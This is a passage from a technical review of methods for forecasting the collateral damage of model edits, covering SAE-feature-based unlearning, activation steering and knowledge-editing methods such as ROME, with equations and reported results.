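The chosen features removed more cyber knowledge but also did more collateral damage. Over the full range of strengths, they had no consistent advantage over random directions. At the strength in the table, both the models trained on chosen features and those trained on random directions gave empty replies to about 90% of a sample of cyber questions. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general breakdown.

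Forecasts from feature overlap can fail partly because an activation can have a component along a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive. Suppose a forget-set activation is $u$ and a retained one is $-2u$, where $u$ is the unit vector along some feature's direction. The feature has strength 1 on the first text and 0 on the second, since SAEs set negative strengths to zero, so we would forecast from overlap that the second text is safe. But its squared length along $u$ is 4, compared with 1 for the forget set, so training the weights to shrink that length puts four times as much pressure on the text that should stay the same. Seo and Kim found this reversal in LLaDA at two of the three stages of writing they examined, where the chosen features were more active on cyber text but ordinary text had more squared length along the features' directions.

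Damage also depends on how the two texts use a shared feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small linear model that learns one task and then another. A feature that the second task never activates gets no update, so it survives. A feature that both tasks use in the same way also survives, while the worst damage falls on features that both tasks use in conflicting ways. The last two cases get the same feature-overlap score. In models with more layers, unshared features were less protected, and some forgetting occurred even between tasks with no features in common.

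*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) found, in another artificial setting, that overlap between feature directions did the most harm to features the network represented weakly, while strongly represented features mostly survived. If language models behave similarly, two subjects with the same overlap could suffer very different losses, and obscure knowledge would probably suffer more.

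### Evidence from shared representations

Despite these complications, there is good evidence that shared internal structure contributes to damage when unlearning changes the weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models on the same Wikipedia articles but separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. For part of the training, biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights. Models that spent a larger share of training under this restriction ended up with activations for biology that were further from those for other subjects.

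The researchers then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the loss on other subjects rose about four times less in the models with the best separation than in the ordinary model. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it rose 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped. In medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology, gradient ascent again did about four times less damage to the models with the best separation, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

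This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the texts and the unlearning methods stayed the same and only the models differed. But the training also confined biology to fewer weights, which may have independently made biology easier to remove. And the experiment compares models, whereas a forecast has to compare subjects within one model.

Li, Sen and colleagues did compare tasks within a model, though for ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. They used their gradient scores to find the components most important to each task, then fine-tuned on one task and tested another. Across 24 pairs of tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, greater overlap between the important components was associated with larger drops in performance on the tested task. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning prevented part of the drop, which suggests the sharing was a cause.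 Their method counts only components that affect the answer, so it is closer to effect weighting than to a simple count of active features.

They also found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the most important components. A forecast of where the weights will move most would therefore not predict where the model will lose the most ability.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, a language model's answers changed more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set in the model's own representation. This agrees with what Dolgova and Stich found in image classifiers, but neither result involves an SAE.

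Another image study gives weaker support than its conclusions suggest. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) tried to make a classifier forget 5,000 of its 40,000 training pictures by resetting and then retraining the weights that mattered most for those pictures. For each forgotten picture, they used the model's internal activations to find the most similar retained picture of the same class. If similarity in representation leads to damage, accuracy should have fallen more on these 4,575 neighbours than on other retained pictures.

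Accuracy on the neighbours was 0.31 points lower than that of a model retrained from scratch, a smaller loss than the 0.49 points on all retained pictures. The paper's discussion gives 0.49 as the figure for the neighbours, but this contradicts its results table. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that pictures that closely resemble many others are easier to relearn during the retraining step.

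The study's other result is more favourable, since avoiding shared weights seems to reduce damage in general. When the researchers chose weights that mattered more to the forgotten pictures than to the retained ones, the gap on the neighbours shrank from 0.31 to 0.04 points and the gap on new test pictures from 2.58 to 0.64. The test-set result is more convincing because the change on the neighbours is only about 12 pictures.

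### The missing comparison with text similarity

No published study appears to have scored SAE feature overlap and text similarity on the same unlearning runs. Hatua and colleagues measured feature overlap but included no text baseline. Su and colleagues forecast damage from text and consider the resulting rankings strong enough for practical triage, but they didn't use an SAE. So there is no direct evidence that feature overlap forecasts unlearning damage better than text similarity does.

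Su and colleagues have already run the unlearning and measured the damage, which is most of the work, so the comparison would be fairly easy to make with their edited models. It would require passing the same texts through the original models with suitable SAEs, computing the overlaps, and checking whether they improve the forecasts.

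## Forecasting the side effects of steering

Steering, like clamping, changes the edited layer in a known way, so a forecast only has to predict how the later layers respond. Researchers can base this prediction on statistics about a feature that are available before steering, or they can measure the effects of many steering vectors and fit a rule that extends to new ones.

### Stability and collateral spread

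Duan tested forecasts made from feature statistics on 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All the dictionaries were public. The first two models had ReLU SAEs, Gemma had JumpReLU SAEs and Llama had TopK SAEs, so differences between the models' results may come from the type of SAE.

Duan applied the push described earlier, which adds a feature's decoder direction $d_f$ at the last token, to 16 passages that activate the feature most strongly, 16 random passages, and 16 that activate it weakly or not at all.

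Stability is the degree to which the push changes the output in the same way every time. If $\Delta\ell_x$ is the change in the logits on passage $x$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over all the passages $C$, then

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left| \cos\left(\Delta\ell_x, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right) \right|.$$

Stability is 1 if all the changes lie along a single line. It was typically about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, and stability this low makes side effects hard to anticipate even in principle.

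Collateral spread is the damage score described earlier. If $\Delta u_{x,j}$ is the change in feature $j$ of a later layer's dictionary, the score is

$$K_f = \frac{\sum_{x} \#\{\, j : |\Delta u_{x,j}| > 0.05 \,\}}{\sum_{x} \lVert \Delta\ell_x \rVert}.$$

If a push moves 12 later features on average and changes the logits by 3.5, its score is 12/3.5, or about 3.4. Another push that moves the same 12 features but changes the logits by 7 has a score of about 1.7. It counts as cleaner because it affects the output more for the same disturbance.

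### Why a feature's neighbours should matter

Duan's choice of statistics rests on the first-order rule given earlier, which takes two steps to derive. Write the strength of later feature $j$ as a function $\phi_j(h)$ of the activation $h$ at the steered layer. Steering moves $h$ to $h + \alpha d_f$. Partway there, at $h + t d_f$, the later feature changes at the rate $\nabla\phi_j(h + t d_f) \cdot d_f$, so the total change is

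$$\Delta u_j = \int_0^{\alpha} \nabla\phi_j(h + t d_f) \cdot d_f \, dt.$$

If the push is small enough that the gradient hardly changes along the way, we can replace it with its value at the start:

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d_f.$$

A later feature $j$ counts as disturbed if $|\nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d_f|$ exceeds $0.05/\alpha$, and the collateral count is roughly the number of disturbed features.

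Suppose a later feature depends only on feature $g$ of the steered layer, with gradient $0.4\,d_g$, and that both decoder directions have length 1. If the cosine between $d_f$ and $d_g$ is 0.5, a push of size 1 along $d_f$ changes the later feature by 0.2, well over the threshold. If the cosine is 0.1, the change is 0.04, which is below the threshold. So steering a feature with close neighbours should affect more later features.

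By the same reasoning, the logits change to first order by $\alpha J(h)\, d_f$, where $J(h)$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to $h$. Since $J$ depends on the passage, a feature is stable only if $J(h)\,d_f$ points in roughly the same direction for every passage.

The approximation has an obvious gap. An SAE feature that is well below its threshold has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts that it will stay inactive however hard we push. Features that steering switches on are exactly the ones a developer would like to know about. Duan's statistics fall into four families:

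| Family | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Decoder geometry | Lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and how close the decoder direction is to its neighbours |
| Activation | How often and how strongly the feature is active, and how evenly its activity is spread over passages |
| Co-activation | How many other features are active at the same time, and how evenly |
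| Direct effect on logits | The size of the decoder direction's contribution to the logits when it skips the later layers, and how concentrated it is on a few tokens |

Closeness to neighbours, which Duan calls crowding, is the average absolute cosine between $d_f$ and its $K$ nearest decoder directions:

$$G_f = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{g \in N_K(f)} |\cos(d_f, d_g)|.$$

The direct effect is the vector $r_f = d_f W_U$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into logits. Computing this vector requires only the weights, while the activation and co-activation statistics also require one pass over ordinary text.

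### How well the statistics rank features

Duan used ridge regression to combine the statistics, fitting it on four fifths of the features to predict the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every feature had a prediction. The main version leaves out how strongly a feature activates. Duan compared it with forecasts that use only how often a feature is active, or only how strongly it activates.

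| Rank correlation | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over eight measures | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Gain over frequency alone | +0.390 | +0.421 | +0.193 | +0.451 |
| Gain over activation strength alone | +0.249 | +0.299 | +0.182 | +0.386 |
| Number of later features moved | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Stability, with effect size and activation strength removed | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

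The statistics clearly help predict side effects in three of the models, and less so in Gemma. But the gains over frequency are less impressive than they look, because frequency alone predicts almost nothing, with an average correlation between 0.01 and 0.07.

The averages are also not quite comparable. For the first three models, four of the eight measures are versions of stability. Llama's eight include the size of the change in the logits, which measures the strength of the edit rather than a side effect and is the easiest of the eight to predict, with a correlation of 0.72. Without that measure, Llama's gain over frequency is about 0.41, no better than Pythia's.

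The number of later features moved has a similar problem, since a stronger push moves more of them. In Llama, the best single predictor of this number was the size of the direct effect on the logits, with a correlation of 0.46, but the same statistic predicted the strength of the intervention better, at 0.67. The most informative result is Duan's for collateral spread per unit of effect in Llama, where the combined statistics reached 0.47, compared with 0.16 for frequency and 0.23 for activation strength.

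No single statistic was the best predictor in every model. In GPT-2, crowding was the best predictor and had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features moved. In Pythia, crowding best predicted stability, with more crowded features being less stable, but the direct effect on the logits best predicted the number of features moved. In Gemma, the best predictor was the length of the encoder vector, which is not part of the first-order argument. Gemma's features are also the least crowded, with an average crowding of 0.18 compared with 0.39 in GPT-2, so crowding may explain less of the variation there. This is only a guess, because the comparison covers just four models and three types of SAE.

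So a developer can't take the formula fitted to one model and apply it to another. The developer first has to steer some features in the new model to fit the regression, and can then rank the remaining thousands without trials.

### Choosing features that steer cleanly

Duan then used the forecast to choose features. Duan fitted a regression on some of the features and used it to rank the others by predicted stability minus predicted collateral spread, with both on a common scale. The highest-ranked features formed a "clean" group and the lowest-ranked a "messy" one. Duan tried to match the groups on predicted strength, then steered with both on new passages.

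| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.682 vs 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281 | Collateral |

The Llama result is the most useful. Collateral spread was 26% lower in the clean group, even though the two groups changed the logits by almost the same amount, and the difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In GPT-2 the reduction was 13%, but it wasn't significant under the stricter of Duan's two corrections, and it disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength. In Pythia, the clean features had larger effects than the messy ones, so the two groups weren't properly matched on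 strength.

Gemma's reduction is only 4%, and that overstates how much the forecast would help a developer. Without a forecast, a developer would pick at random from all the plausible features, not just the worst ones. Randomly chosen Gemma features scored 0.434, almost the same as the clean group's 0.433. For Gemma, the forecast could identify some features to avoid but no especially good ones.

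Duan also repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000. The statistics still predicted side effects, with a gain of 0.420 over frequency, but the advantage in collateral spread shrank (0.248 against 0.293) and was no longer significant. The model and passages were the same, so the advantage in spread depends on the dictionary.

A larger limitation is that the forecast ranks features by how much disturbance they cause, but doesn't show which abilities will suffer. For instance, steering towards refusal has lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, but a developer couldn't have used the collateral score to predict which ones, because Duan measured the damage in later SAE features and not on any benchmark.

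Text similarity wasn't among the baselines either. There is no evaluation set here to compare with the edit, but a text-based forecast could instead embed the passages that activate a feature and predict wider side effects for features with more varied passages. Until someone tries this, it is unclear whether decoder geometry is more informative about side effects than the feature's top texts are.

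### Features that read and features that write

A feature that barely affects the output is also a poor choice, because the developer has to steer more strongly to get the intended change, and stronger steering does more damage. Arad and colleagues developed two scores to separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that drive what the model writes.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most when applied directly to the logits, much as in Duan's direct-effect statistics. Call this set $L$. To compute the input score, take the passages that activate the feature strongly, and let $T$ be the tokens on which it is most active, one from each passage. Then

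$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

A score of 0.8 means that in four passages out of five, the feature is most active on a word that it also promotes.

For the output score, Arad and colleagues strongly amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They find the token in $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

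$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{after} - P_{before},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is approximately the rise in that token's probability. The feature for "primary" described earlier has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in a later layer that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

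In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Features in between scored low on both. The few features that scored high on both tended to produce words that follow their top token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

Filtering by output score made steering more effective. Dropping features that scored below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of intended tokens per generated text, initially between 0.5 and 0.6, by about 0.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no real difference. The test is partly circular because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses.

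AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. It grades whether the steered text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. The table gives the average score for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
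| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a method of light retraining | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's result, but compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the other methods had to attempt all the concepts. The filter doesn't help a developer who needs to steer towards one of the excluded concepts.

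The output score forecasts whether an edit will work and is only indirectly related to collateral damage. It also requires running the edited model, so it is in effect a very small trial edit. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to forecast from geometry how much steering strength a developer will need, which varies widely. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 didn't respond adequately even at the highest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

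That seems to contradict the finding that later features drive the output best, probably because the two studies scale a push differently. Arad and colleagues scale it to the strongest feature active at the same point, whereas *Look Before You Steer* uses a fixed range of strengths at every layer. Activations generally grow larger in later layers, so a push of a given size that is strong at layer 20 may be weak at layer 36.

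### A map learned from 50,000 steering vectors

In 2024, before any of these studies, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, took the more expensive route of learning from trials. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), first measures what a steering vector does to the text that the model writes. They let the steered model continue a prompt many times, run the resulting texts through the ordinary model, and average how active each SAE feature is. Subtracting the same averages for unsteered text gives the effect vector

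$$y = \mathbb{E}_{steered}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{unsteered}[f(x)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of feature strengths. Unlike Duan's measurement, this one includes everything that follows from the first steered word, because each word the model writes influences the next.

A feature's label does not reliably predict the effect of steering with it. In the measurements, for example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on the names of months, but adding its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years. This happens because the feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year usually comes next. The ten features whose activity rose most include those for the number two, the last digit of a year and the digit zero, but none for months.

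Decoder directions were also a poor guide in another comparison, on an earlier Gemma model. The features closest in direction to a wedding feature included ones for parents and siblings, while those with similar effects on the text included ones for ceremonies, venues and invitations. Chalnev and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but the examples suggest that a forecast based only on nearby decoder directions will miss many of the features that steering changes.

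To forecast the effects of new vectors, they measured $y$ for 50,000 steering vectors, all of them decoder directions from a larger dictionary for the same layer. They then fitted a linear map,

$$\hat{y} = xM + b,$$

where $x$ is the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted change in each of 16,384 features. Column $M_j$ contains the weights for predicting feature $j$. The constant $b$ is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the vector, and it consists mostly of changes in very common features. To steer towards feature $j$, they use

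$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert},$$

again scaled to length 1. The first term is the direction with the greatest predicted effect on feature $j$. The second reduces the changes that nearly all steering causes.

The protection for other features comes from how Chalnev and colleagues collected the data, not from an explicit term in this formula. They increased the strength of each vector until the model's loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded the effects at that point. Suppose vectors A and B both raise a wedding feature by 0.02 per unit of strength, but B disturbs the model much more, so it reaches the loss limit at strength 25 while A reaches it at strength 100. The recorded effect is then 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The map therefore learns how much of the intended effect a direction gives for a fixed amount of general damage, and it favours A.

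For each of nine topics, GPT-4o-mini graded whether the steered texts discussed the topic and whether they were coherent. The final score was the product of the two grades, each scaled from 0 to 1. At each method's best steering strength, SAE-TS averaged 0.360 on Gemma-2-2B. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with the average difference between activations on examples with and without the topic, scored 0.217, and the plain decoder direction scored 0.129. The lead was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where SAE-TS scored 0.338, CAA 0.253 and the decoder direction 0.218.

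Chalnev and colleagues don't report how accurately the map predicts the effects of vectors it wasn't trained on, which would be the most relevant figure for forecasting. One of their comparisons gives some reason for doubt. They used the map to solve for a vector that should change the target feature and leave all the others alone. This method makes full use of the predicted side effects, but it scored only 0.120, less than the plain decoder direction. Because there are far more features than dimensions, no vector can leave all the others unchanged, and solving for one can magnify small errors in $M$. The success of SAE-TS shows that the map helps to choose good vectors, but it provides little evidence about whether the map can identify what a given vector will disturb.

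### Successors to SAE-Targeted Steering

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same maps. Its method, FGAA, compares texts with and without the desired behaviour and targets the set of features that differ most, rather than one feature chosen by hand. Before selecting these features, it drops any that are active on more than 1% of tokens or that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes FGAA as combining work that learns a general map from steering vectors to their effects with work that builds a vector for a particular task from examples.

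In the same tests, FGAA scored higher than SAE-TS on both Gemma-2-2B (0.470 to 0.365) and Gemma-2-9B (0.398 to 0.347). Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Soo and colleagues searched for the best number of features to target. On the larger model, CAA was still best for some topics.

Soo and colleagues also measured damage to general ability, which Chalnev and colleagues had not. They tested Gemma-2-2B on a sample of MMLU questions while steering it towards anger, Christian evangelism or conspiracy theories. With all four methods, accuracy stayed close to its original level below a strength of about 50, then fell sharply between 50 and 150. Perplexity on ordinary web text began to rise noticeably at a strength of about 40, also with every method. Choosing the vector with a learned map improved the steered text but didn't prevent the damage, and a developer could have predicted most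 of the damage from the strength alone.

The work needed to build a map also limits its use. Soo and colleagues worked only at layer 12 because each layer needs its own map, collecting the training data takes a long time, and the only public maps for these models were for that layer. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce side effects by training a sparse replacement for part of the steered layer instead of forecasting what a vector will do.

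### Forecasting which behaviours will change

The study that comes closest to forecasting particular side effects uses no SAE. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing requests. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards each behaviour they could reliably control, about 50 per model. Another language model graded the answers, about 128,000 per steered model, on all 67 behaviours. This gave a grid showing how steering towards one behaviour affected each of the others.

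Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Symmetric measures, such as the cosine between two steering vectors, text similarity and intersection over union, can't predict these pairs correctly because they give the same forecast in both directions.

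Ong and colleagues therefore describe the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour $i$ is represented by its steering vector $v_i$. The affected behaviour $j$ is represented by a probe $r_j$, a direction in a later layer along which activations predict the grade for that behaviour. A linear map $W$ connects the two layers. It predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and the forecast is

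$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

The forecast uses the first-order rule again. If the grade is approximately $r_j \cdot W h$, its gradient with respect to $h$ is $W^{\top} r_j$, and the forecast is the inner product of that gradient with $v_i$. Ong and colleagues fitted $W$ and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 answers from the unsteered model, so the forecast requires no steering trials.

They held out each steered behaviour in turn and measured how well each method ranked its effects from the strongest suppression to the strongest increase:

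| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written descriptions | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine, corrected for what all the vectors share | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the map, $v_i \cdot r_j$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Average effect on each behaviour in other trials | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
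| Effects of the most similar behaviour already tried | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

This is the first result in this report where a forecast from the model's internals beats one from text on the same edits. However, the text baseline is weak because it compares short definitions of the behaviours rather than embeddings of texts that display them. The internal forecast also beats predicting the average effect on each behaviour, so its accuracy doesn't come only from identifying which behaviours are easily disturbed.

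However, that simple average is better at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked as most likely to change, 42% to 54% were among the top tenth of measured effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the internal forecast. The internal forecast's supposed strength was predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, but Ong and colleagues could not statistically distinguish it from the plain cosine between steering vectors on this task. Among the effects it predicted to be largest, the internal forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases. The cosine was right in 66% to 75%, and always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%.

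The correlations in the table also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Across all 67, the internal forecast's correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-4B, using the average effect on each behaviour as the forecast did better, at 0.26. The grades are uncertain too, because although a second model agreed closely with the first, a human rater met the preset standard of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The behaviours are mostly matters of style and conduct, so the results may not apply to a loss of knowledge in a subject such as virology.

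When a developer has results from past trials, they are still the best guide. Predicting the same effects as those of the most similar behaviour already tried gave the highest correlations in the table, and adding the internal forecast raised them slightly, from 0.518 to 0.550 in Gemma-3-12B.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's prediction with the real change in activations from a steered run, the forecast hardly improved, to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. When they also refitted the probes to the effects measured in other steering runs, it rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A direction that detects a behaviour in ordinary text is evidently a poor guide to how steering changes that behaviour, much as the month feature was a poor guide to the years it produced.

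## Forecasts from gradients, weights and hidden representations

A developer can also forecast damage without a dictionary, using the model's gradients, its hidden activations or a record of what past edits broke. These methods don't require training an SAE, and they don't depend on whether its features are real. A forecast from features therefore has to beat both these methods and text similarity.

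### Similarity of gradients

The gradient of an answer's probability gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Suppose an edit makes the old answer $a_x$ to question $q_x$ less likely by moving the weights a small step $\eta$ against its gradient. To first order, the probability of the answer $a_y$ to another question $q_y$ then changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y).$$

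If the two gradients point the same way, the second answer loses probability too. If they are at right angles, it stays the same. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this into a measure called GradSim:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right).$$

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B with two knowledge-editing methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT. Their questions came from RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts related to an edited one. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. GradSim predicted how well such changes carried over, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85. The data fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and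 unsuccessful edits. A correlation across two clusters can be high even if the measure orders the facts poorly within each cluster.

GradSim also helps explain three kinds of editing failure. After the DiCaprio edit, both models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the plain and negated statements were very similar. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and "Syria" had a much higher GradSim with the edit than "Arabic" did. In Baichuan, a Chinese–English model, edits in one language often failed to carry over to the other, and GradSim between the two languages was near zero. The problem with negation is high GradSim, although the paper's conclusion links all three failures to low GradSim.

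The most important result for collateral damage is in Qin and colleagues' appendix. Two of the six RippleEdits tasks contain facts that should stay the same after the edit, so these are the tasks that matter to a developer forecasting damage. On both, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's probability. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GradSim is relevant where knowledge is supposed to change. But the first-order argument applies equally to welcome and unwelcome changes, so GradSim should have worked on these tasks too.

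### Hidden states against gradients

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSim against a simpler measure, CLaRE. CLaRE runs each fact's prompt through the model up to one layer, about a third of the way in, and takes the activation $h$ at the last token of the subject. The forecast for two facts is the cosine similarity between their activations, $\cos(h_i, h_j)$.

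For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts from a collection of 11,427 facts. Each pair had one fact to edit and one control fact. They made the edits with five methods and measured two effects on the control fact: how much the log-probability of its original answer changed, and how far the logits moved. The table gives the rank correlation with each effect, averaged over the five methods.

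| Effect and forecast | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, GradSim | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Change in log-probability, CLaRE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Shift in logits, GradSim | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Shift in logits, CLaRE | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

CLaRE did better with every model, method and measure. Part of the reason may be visible in a single weight matrix with input $k$ and gradient $g$ at its output. For one token,

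$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos(k_x, k_y)\,\cos(g_x, g_y).$$

If the inputs have a cosine of 0.8 and the output gradients a cosine of 0.1, GradSim is only 0.08. A gradient step on $x$ still moves the output for $y$ in proportion to the inner product of the inputs, as in the earlier calculation for gradient ascent. To first order, that movement hardly affects the answer to $y$. But real edits aren't small, so the first-order estimate may not hold, and the logits can shift even if the answer's probability doesn't.

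The absolute correlations are probably too high. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts under one of the five methods, which makes them easier to rank than a random sample. The Llama figures are also inconsistent. The first table gives CLaRE correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the logit shift, but a second gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what the paper describes as the same pairs and edits. Even the lower figures are higher than GradSim's.

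Like KL divergence, both measures of damage count improvements as harm. Each set of 1,000 pairs also pools many edits, so differences in edit strength could account for some of the correlation. Plots for single edits show the same upward trend. Control facts change little below a cosine of about 0.7 and increasingly more above it.

Above a cosine of 0.7, the outcome varies a lot. After an edit that changed Denmark's capital to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, although the two facts had a cosine of 0.88. The two facts also have almost the same wording, and Baser and colleagues did not include a text baseline, so it is unclear how much of CLaRE's accuracy comes from recognising similar sentences.

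### Overlap between keys

For ROME and related methods, the disturbance at the edited layer follows exactly from the formula for the edit. These methods treat one weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a "key", the vector representing a subject, into a "value", the vector from which later layers read the fact. To change the value for key $k_e$ to $v_e$, ROME sets

$$W' = W + \frac{\delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}, \qquad \delta = v_e - W k_e,$$

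where $C = KK^{\top}$ and the columns of $K$ are the keys of the knowledge to preserve. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_e$ gives $Wk_e + \delta = v_e$, as intended. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens to any other key $k_j$:

$$W'k_j - Wk_j = p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}.$$

The other fact therefore receives a fraction $p$ of the change meant for the edited one. If $p$ is 0, its value is unaffected, and if $p$ is 1, it gets the whole change.

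The matrix $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share, which can reverse a ranking by cosine. Suppose $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the edited key is $(2, 1)$. A fact with key $(2, -1)$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the edited key but $p = 0$, because the products of their components, 4 and −1, cancel after the first is divided by 4. A fact with key $(0, 1)$ has a cosine of only 0.45 but $p = 0.5$. The cosine ranks the first fact as more at risk, but the edit disturbs only the second. Unlike a cosine, $p$ can also differ depending on which of two facts the developer edits.

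With repeated edits, the disturbances add up to $\sum_i p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\delta_i$. Hu and colleagues argue that this accumulation is the fundamental reason ROME and MEMIT ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits. They say the total grows linearly with the number of edits, though it could grow more slowly if terms with opposite signs cancel.

They measured $p$ between 128 facts in every layer of 11 models, from GPT2-Small to Llama-2-13B. Every layer had some pairs with nonzero $p$. Most values were close to 0 and a few were very large, so an edit should barely disturb most facts and strongly disturb a few. This suits forecasting, because a short list of facts could include most of the damage.

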